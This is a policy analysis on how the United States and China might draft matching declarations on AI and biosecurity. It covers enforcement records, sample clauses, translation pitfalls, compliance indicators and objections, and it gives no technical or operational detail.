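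China's rules on AI have even less statutory protection. The AI Safety Governance Framework is not a statute and is on its third version in two years. The 2023 measures on generative AI are binding, but they are a ministry rule with "interim" in the title.

### What Chinese enforcement cases show

When the Biosecurity Law took effect in April 2021, Chinese legal experts warned people who handle biological materials to take it seriously, as Lew reported in *Legal experts urge people to take new Chinese biosecurity law seriously*. The published cases since then suggest that officials enforce the rules much more strictly in some parts of the field than in others.

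In the largest recent case, customs officers in Guangzhou broke up a network in 2025 that had illegally exported more than 100,000 blood samples from pregnant women, according to the state-linked Global Times. The network operated in 23 provincial-level regions and made over 30 million yuan. Global Times reported the case alongside warnings from the Ministry of State Security that foreign organisations were collecting Chinese genetic material under cover of tourism and research.

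Earlier enforcement was less visible. In October 2018 the science ministry posted six penalty decisions on genetic resources, the oldest from 2015. An outsider looking for cases in 2017 might have wrongly concluded that nobody enforced the rules.

Chinese authorities have also acted after biological scandals and accidents. In 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui, the scientist who had created gene-edited babies, to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan. Chinese law had no specific offence of implanting edited embryos, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally. The Standing Committee added a specific offence the following year. Also in 2019, a vaccine factory in Lanzhou released *Brucella* bacteria in its exhaust and infected more than 10,000 people. Officials cancelled its approval to make the vaccines and punished eight people.

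These cases show that China can enforce biological rules severely, especially when it sees a foreign threat or a public scandal. They are much weaker evidence about routine compliance. There appears to be no published case of officials punishing a laboratory under the Biosecurity Law for doing high-risk pathogen research without approval. Some cases may have gone unpublished, as the genetic resources cases did for years, but a foreign government can't rely on that.

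### Whether to cite only statutes

Some drafters would leave out of matching commitments any rule that a president or a ministry can change alone. The American record strongly supports this view. If Biden had told Xi in Lima in November 2024 that the United States would require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen, within six months it would have been unclear whether the requirement applied, and it would have stayed unclear for another eighteen months. China would then have had good reason to doubt the next American declaration.

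Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to codify the screening requirement because "policy whiplash between administrations" could weaken suppliers' commercial incentive to invest in screening. It also wants the statute to provide for regular updates, which would avoid problems like the one the smallpox definition created.

The opposing view is that a declaration can help a weak rule survive. A president who wants to drop a rule his country has cited to a rival has to explain the change abroad, and officials who want to keep the rule have an extra argument. On this view, a declaration limited to statutes would protect the rules that need it least, since neither government is likely to legalise biological weapons or stop licensing exports of anthrax.

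Executive Order 11850 offers some support for this. President Gerald Ford issued it in April 1975 to limit the military use of riot control agents and herbicides, which helped settle a dispute with the Senate over ratifying the 1925 Geneva Protocol on chemical and biological warfare. No president revoked the order in the next fifty years, and in 1997 the Senate made keeping it a condition of its consent to the Chemical Weapons Convention. This is good evidence that an executive order can last when it is tied to an international commitment, but the Senate's interest probably protected the order more than foreign opinion did. The 2014 climate announcement had no such protection, and it did not keep the American power station rule in place.

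A declaration probably makes a rule only slightly harder to repeal, and only if it identifies the rule precisely enough for others to notice the repeal. That effect seems too small to justify a firm promise based on an executive policy, but it does justify mentioning the policy, provided the text makes clear what kind of rule it is.

### Choices for a drafter

The safest choice is to cite only statutes. For the United States, these would cover the weapons ban, the select agent programme and export licensing. For China, they would be the Biosecurity Law, the Criminal Law and the Export Control Law. The text would stay accurate for longer, but it would leave out the new American screening policy and almost everything either country has written about AI models. The details under a statute could also still change, for example if an agency removed a pathogen from its list.

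A drafter who wants to include executive measures can date them. "As of December 2026, federal policy prohibits funding for dangerous gain-of-function research" will remain accurate whatever a later president does. But that statement doesn't commit the United States to keeping the policy, so it works best with a renewal date. Order 14292 requires reviews of the research and screening policies at least every four years, so by July and November 2030. A renewal in the spring of 2029 would be more useful because it would show whether the next American administration accepted the commitment.

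A renewal date would also let a government drop an outdated safeguard without breaking its commitment. Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio welcomed the November policy but wrote that screening could become less robust as technology changes, and that they would shift their priorities if it did.

The third choice, a promise of notice, would work for both statutes and executive measures. Each government would tell the other perhaps 30 days before it repealed or weakened a rule it had cited. Both already publish many draft laws and regulations for comment, so this would often require little extra work. Notice would matter most for American executive orders and Chinese ministry decisions, which can take effect without warning.

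Neither government can promise advance notice of every change. A president doesn't control when a court rules or when Congress lets a programme expire. For such changes, the declaration could require notice within 30 days afterwards. The yearly reports under the Biological Weapons Convention would be too slow. If a government dropped a rule in January 2025, the change would first appear in the report due on 15 April 2026, almost fifteen months later.

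## Drafting the two declarations clause by clause

The closest existing text to a pair of declarations on AI and biology is NTI and CACDA's *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026). CACDA, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, is a non-governmental body with close ties to China's Foreign Ministry. The statement came out of a Track II dialogue (unofficial talks between experts) that the two organisations held in Beijing in November 2025. Neither can commit its government, but the statement shows drafters which ideas American and Chinese specialists were willing to sign in the same words.

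### The seven calls of the NTI–CACDA statement

NTI and CACDA make seven requests of "the international community". The two governments could already say different things about each:

1. **Make cooperation against non-state misuse of biology a priority.** This is a matter of policy, but both governments could support it by citing their criminal bans on biological weapons.
2. **Join international efforts to assess new biological risks.** Neither country's law requires this.
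3. **Invest in biosecurity technology, including safeguards for AI used in biology.** The United States could cite NIST's work on verifying screening tools, and China could cite the chapter on national capacity in its Biosecurity Law. Neither could say that its law makes AI developers install safeguards against biological misuse.
4. **Pursue mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers.** The United States could claim this for federally funded researchers once its policy takes full effect. China could not claim it yet.
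5. **Support experts in writing joint standards for oversight of dual-use research.** Both governments have oversight of their own, but there is no joint standard to cite.
6. **Develop frameworks against mirror life.** The United States could say that it does not fund the creation of mirror organisms, while China could cite only a general ethics review. NTI and CACDA also say that such organisms "should never be created", which goes further than either country's law.
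7. **Train future biosecurity specialists through exchanges and workshops.** This depends on budgets and visas, not on biosecurity law.

NTI and CACDA call for mandatory screening requirements "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices", so one country could use a grant condition and the other a ministry rule. A drafter could borrow that phrase for other subjects where the two countries have the same aim but different legal routes.

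In their statement, NTI and CACDA seek only to stop "non-state actors" from misusing biology and make no request about military programmes. This probably made the text easier to sign, because neither side had to discuss its own country's past or present defence work.

### Six sample clauses

The wordings in the next table are the author's own examples, and neither government has proposed them. Each strong wording goes further than at least one country could honestly say or would accept, while each weak one is true but commits nobody to anything. The last column has a sentence that each government could publish separately. "The annex" means a short list of agents that both countries already control.

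| Subject | Strong wording | Weak wording | American basis | Chinese basis | Wording both could use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State programmes | "Our armed forces will not use AI in any work on pathogens." | "We oppose biological weapons." | BWC, Article I | BWC, Article I | "We reaffirm Article I of the BWC. We consider that it covers designing a biological agent with AI for hostile purposes, even if nobody has made the agent." |
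| Private development | "We punish anyone who designs a dangerous pathogen on a computer." | "We take bioterrorism seriously." | Section 175 | Biosecurity Law, Article 61; Criminal Law, Article 125 | "Our law prohibits anyone from developing, making, acquiring or possessing a biological weapon by any means, including with AI. Serious violations can bring long prison sentences. We will keep this prohibition in force." |
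| Synthetic DNA | "We require every supplier to screen every order." | "We encourage screening." | Screening policy of November 2026 | None yet | "By the end of 2027 we will require the life scientists we fund to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers." |
| High-risk research | "We prohibit dangerous gain-of-function research." | "We oversee high-risk research." | Research policy of July 2026 | Regulation on pathogen laboratories; pathogen catalogue | "We do not let researchers we fund do work that could make an agent in the annex significantly more dangerous unless officials have reviewed it." |
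| AI models | "We require developers to test every advanced model for biological misuse before release." | "We support safe AI." | Voluntary testing by CAISI | 2023 measures on generative AI, which do not name biology | "We recognise that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. We will exchange methods of testing models for this risk at least once a year." |
| Notice | "We will report every AI incident involving biology within 24 hours." | "We will stay in contact." | No federal reporting duty on AI developers | Duty on AI services to report illegal content | "We will tell the other government 30 days before we repeal or weaken a rule cited here, or within 30 days after a change we did not control. If we learn of an attempt to make a biological weapon with AI that could endanger the other country, we will warn it without delay." |

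The clause on private development is the only one that simply restates both countries' domestic law. It makes no claim about enforcement, because outsiders can see little of how China enforces its law.

The first sentence of the clause on state programmes repeats a duty that both countries already have under the BWC. The second settles whether a design that exists only as a computer file counts as development, which the BWC does not specify. Government lawyers might resist settling that point in a political text. If they did, the first sentence could stay, but nobody should present it as a new commitment.

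The screening clause promises action by a set date because China has no existing rule to describe. The United States would be promising what its policy will already require from October 2027, and China could meet its commitment by making screening a condition of state research grants. If China won't accept a date, it would be better for the United States to make the promise alone than for both countries to weaken the wording to "encourage", because readers could then see the gap between the two declarations.

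In the research clause, each country would declare that it does not let borderline experiments go ahead without review. The clause is worded as a negative because the United States cannot yet say that a federal panel reviews these experiments. It can probably make the negative statement, since agencies have paused them. China's system of experiment approvals supports the same statement. The statement would become false for the United States if an agency lifted the pause before the panel was working.

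For AI models, the two governments could promise little more than an exchange of methods. Bessent has already proposed one, and an expert quoted by China Daily listed model safety testing among the areas for limited cooperation.

Several specialists would ask for more. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, wants common guidelines on what models may produce, including on biological subjects. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection by American and Chinese experts, Chan warns of "safety arbitrage", in which a malicious user picks whichever country's models have the weakest restrictions. Qi Haotian, in the same collection, proposes starting with "parallel adoption of baseline safety practices", such as guardrails on chemical and biological outputs. Qi's proposal would suit a later version of the testing clause, once both governments have a rule to cite.

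The notice clause says "if we learn" because a government can only pass on what it knows. The American experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly gave examples of hacking, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. One of them, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, also counted deliberate attacks using AI as incidents, which would include an attempt to make a weapon. The drafters could require a warning by the time prosecutors bring charges, or earlier if the other country is in danger. That would tie the duty to an event that both legal systems already recognise.

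Each declaration should also name a contact in a health or biosecurity agency, so that a warning about a pathogen reaches someone who understands it. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) describes the current incident channel as little more than an open line between Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng.

### How a draft can fail

A clause can fail in translation even when both governments intend to keep it. Suppose the notice clause referred to an "AI *anquan* incident". Because *anquan* means both safety and security, an American official might expect reports of accidents, while a Chinese official might also expect reports of attacks and leaked secrets. Nobody would notice the difference until one government failed to report something the other thought was covered. Naming the event, such as "an accidental release" or "an attempt to make a weapon", would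 avoid this problem.

"Misuse" has a similar problem because it could be translated into Chinese as either *wuyong*, which suggests using something wrongly or by mistake, or *lanyong*, which means abusing it. Chinese official texts often pair the two words. If the clause is about terrorists, the Chinese version should say *lanyong* or use a phrase for malicious use.

The two accounts of the September agreement already differ in this way. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that the White House promised a channel for "SI incidents" and China's State Council promised one for "AI incidents". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, which may not exist yet, so a literal reader could conclude that the American text excludes an ordinary chatbot or a protein-design tool. If an American declaration has to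 use "super intelligence", it should add that the term covers every system that other governments call AI, and AI tools built for biology in particular.

Some clauses fail because one side cannot enforce them. If China had declared in 2025 that it required developers to test every advanced model for biological misuse, Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K2.5 without a safety evaluation would have shown within months that the declaration was wrong. The same declaration by the United States would have failed as soon as a developer declined to give CAISI access, since CAISI cannot require it. Either failure would be public, and the other government could reasonably ask what else in the declaration was inaccurate.

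A promise that only restates the BWC fails in a less obvious way. The two governments could publish it without any official having to issue an order, write a rule or spend money. A drafter can test for this by asking who would have to do something differently after publication.

The BWC's exception for protective and other peaceful purposes applies to agents, not to weapons, so a drafter who writes "except for defensive purposes" may widen it by accident. *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), a glossary by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, divides weapons in general into offensive and defensive ones. A reader who applied that division to biology could conclude that a "defensive" biological weapon was lawful. A government could then answer every question about a suspicious project with the word "defensive" and explain nothing further. Copying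 the treaty's phrase avoids this, and both governments could add that they will list their defence work in their yearly confidence-building reports.

### Proposals for a shared vocabulary

American and Chinese experts have been comparing their terms for several years. Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held 14 rounds of Track II talks since October 2019, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The two hosts still use different names for the subject, which Brookings calls AI and "national security" and CISS calls AI and "international security".

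Each team writes its own glossary and shows it to the other, rather than negotiating one set of definitions. Brookings has expanded its *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) twice, most recently in January 2026. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two teams proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each wrote its own definitions of nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part in the talks, told China Daily that the aim was to understand "why we define things differently" as well as to agree on definitions.

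This method suits parallel declarations well, since each government could attach its own definitions and the other could object before publication. But the American glossary has no entries for biosecurity, pathogens or synthesis screening, and a drafter who borrowed some of its existing entries would run into trouble:

- Brookings defines a "catastrophic risk" partly as an event that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population. In the United States that is about 68 million people. California's AI law sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so a biological attack could be catastrophic in Sacramento and fall far short of the glossary's definition.
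- "Dual-use technology" in the glossary means technology with both civil and military uses. Biologists usually mean research that could do good or harm, whoever carries it out.
- "Loss of control" in the glossary means that people can no longer direct or oversee an AI system. Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework also uses the phrase for weapons knowledge getting into the wrong hands.

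Other proposals would classify risks rather than define terms. After the September summit, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, quoted someone close to the Chinese negotiators on plans for the November round. UDN's *11月AI對話…中美推風險通報機制 置更廣泛交流框架中* (2026) reported that the negotiators wanted to discuss common classes and grades of AI risk and to settle which incidents each side must report, how soon, and with what information. Yuyuan Tantian argued that later coordination would be impossible if the two sides could not agree on what a major risk was.

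Sun Chenghao, a contributor to the collection by Xiao and colleagues, likewise wants the two countries to promote risk tiers that more governments could accept. Tsinghua CISS has also suggested borrowing the categories of the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio. The categories are misuse by non-state actors, malfunction of advanced systems, and systemic risks.

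The categories in Bengio's report would help with a declaration on biology. Five of the six sample clauses are wholly or partly about deliberate misuse by private actors, and officials could describe them that way without choosing between "safety" and "security". The categories also come from an international group, so neither government would be adopting the other's list. They don't cover how serious an incident must be before a government reports it, so the declaration would use the grades proposed by the Chinese side for that.

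Agreement seems possible. McGlynn and Ding (2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese documents on AI governance in their original languages and found strong or moderate overlap in several areas. However, their material includes corporate documents, and a concern shared by two companies does not give their governments a legal definition. A glossary for the declarations could be short. The BWC already defines "biological weapon", and the annex would settle which agents count, so the remaining terms to define are "AI", "misuse", "screening", "official review" and "incident".

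### Public signs that a government is keeping its word

| Clause | Sign of compliance | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| State programmes | Fuller entries on defence laboratories in the yearly reports; China opens its reports to the public | A government will not explain a declared project, or an undeclared one comes to light |
| Private development | Published convictions; the text of the ban stays the same | The legislature narrows the ban, or prosecutors drop a strong case without explanation |
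| Synthetic DNA | China publishes a grant condition; NIST publishes its standards; both publish totals of suppliers tested and penalised | The end of 2027 passes without a rule, or funded laboratories ignore it and keep their grants |
| High-risk research | The American panel publishes its annual report; China publishes the number of experiments it approved and refused | A scientific paper describes an experiment that officials should have reviewed and did not |
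| AI models | Testing specialists meet and publish a list of the methods they discussed; test reports include biology | A year passes without an exchange |
| Notice | Notice arrives before the change appears in an official journal | The other government learns of the change from the press |

Scientific papers are an underrated source of evidence because researchers usually describe their methods in detail. In October 2022, a team at Boston University posted a paper about a laboratory-made hybrid of two coronavirus variants. An official at the federal agency that had supported the team said the team's grant applications had not described the experiment. The university replied that it had met all its obligations. Outsiders learned of the dispute only because the team had posted the paper.

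An absence of published penalties proves little either way, so the most useful signs are documents that a government has promised to produce by a certain date. If it misses the date, that is itself evidence. Most of the signs in the table are currently voluntary, so if the drafters want to rely on the yearly totals of suppliers or experiments, they should require them in the declarations.

### Objections and replies

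American critics could argue that matching declarations reward the country with weaker enforcement. When two governments publish the same sentence, readers tend to assume that the two systems work equally well. A government that doesn't enforce its rule then gets the same diplomatic credit as one that does, without placing the same burdens on its companies. This worry is strongest for AI. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls advanced Chinese AI systems a serious and growing threat to US national security. A declaration could make American officials less watchful about Chinese models that answer dangerous questions more readily than American ones do.

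The objection is right about any clause that claims current testing or enforcement, so the sample clauses on AI models and private development make no such claim. It is less convincing as a reason to have no declarations. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, also think Chinese open models are riskier, and conclude that the two governments should discuss the risk. If malicious users look for the weakest safeguards anywhere, the United States gains more from a modest improvement in China than from another improvement at home. Chinese enforcement also isn't weaker in every field. China's research rules cover private companies, which the American rules mostly do not.

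Declarations could also distract both governments from passing binding laws. Officials and legislators have limited time. A president who has just announced an understanding with China could tell Congress that the problem is under control, and companies that want to avoid regulation could say the same. In China, a ministry could treat the declaration as sufficient and never publish its missing lists. Zheng Lefeng, another contributor to the Brookings collection, describes even the 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons as "largely symbolic".

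There is no good evidence that a declaration speeds up legislation, so this danger is real, but drafting can reduce it. A promise on synthetic DNA with a deadline puts pressure on China to write a rule, and a clause limited to publicly funded researchers makes it clear that the American rule covers no one else. The drafters should not fill such gaps with vague language. If a declaration omits AI testing duties, a legislator can see that there are none, whereas "we support safe AI" could make it seem that someone has dealt with the matter.

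The hardest objection to answer is that neither side can check the other. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings points out that biological laboratories and computers are harder for inspectors to find than nuclear sites because they are smaller and less distinctive. A hidden weapons programme could look like a vaccine laboratory, and its AI system could run in any data centre. More openness could also be risky. Guest and Williams, who studied unofficial US–China talks on AI, warn that exchanges can reveal how capable a country's systems are or spread knowledge of how to build dangerous ones.

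This objection is correct for the clause on state programmes. Neither government should reduce its intelligence work or its defences because the other has reaffirmed Article I. The other clauses are mostly about rules, deadlines and publications, which a foreign embassy can check by reading them. O'Hanlon does not consider the effort hopeless, and he supports screening the people who want to use advanced DNA synthesis tools. Guest and Williams's concern is a reason for the testing clause to promise an exchange of methods rather than detailed results.

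Mutual suspicion could still prevent drafting from starting. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). In September, Wu Xinbo of Fudan University in Shanghai said Washington might be using the AI dialogue to delay China's progress and that China "must be very careful", according to World Journal's *中美博弈新戰場／中學者：美想藉AI對話 拖延中國發展*. He still wanted the two countries to consider drawing up a set of rules.

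The sample clauses give Beijing less to fear than most American proposals because none of them limits the capabilities of Chinese models or their release. Washington would also benefit from the process. Former American officials told Chow (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026) that talks on AI safety give the United States valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials will know this, and they would learn similar things about the United States. The drafters could start with the clauses on private development and notice of rule changes, which reveal the least about either country.
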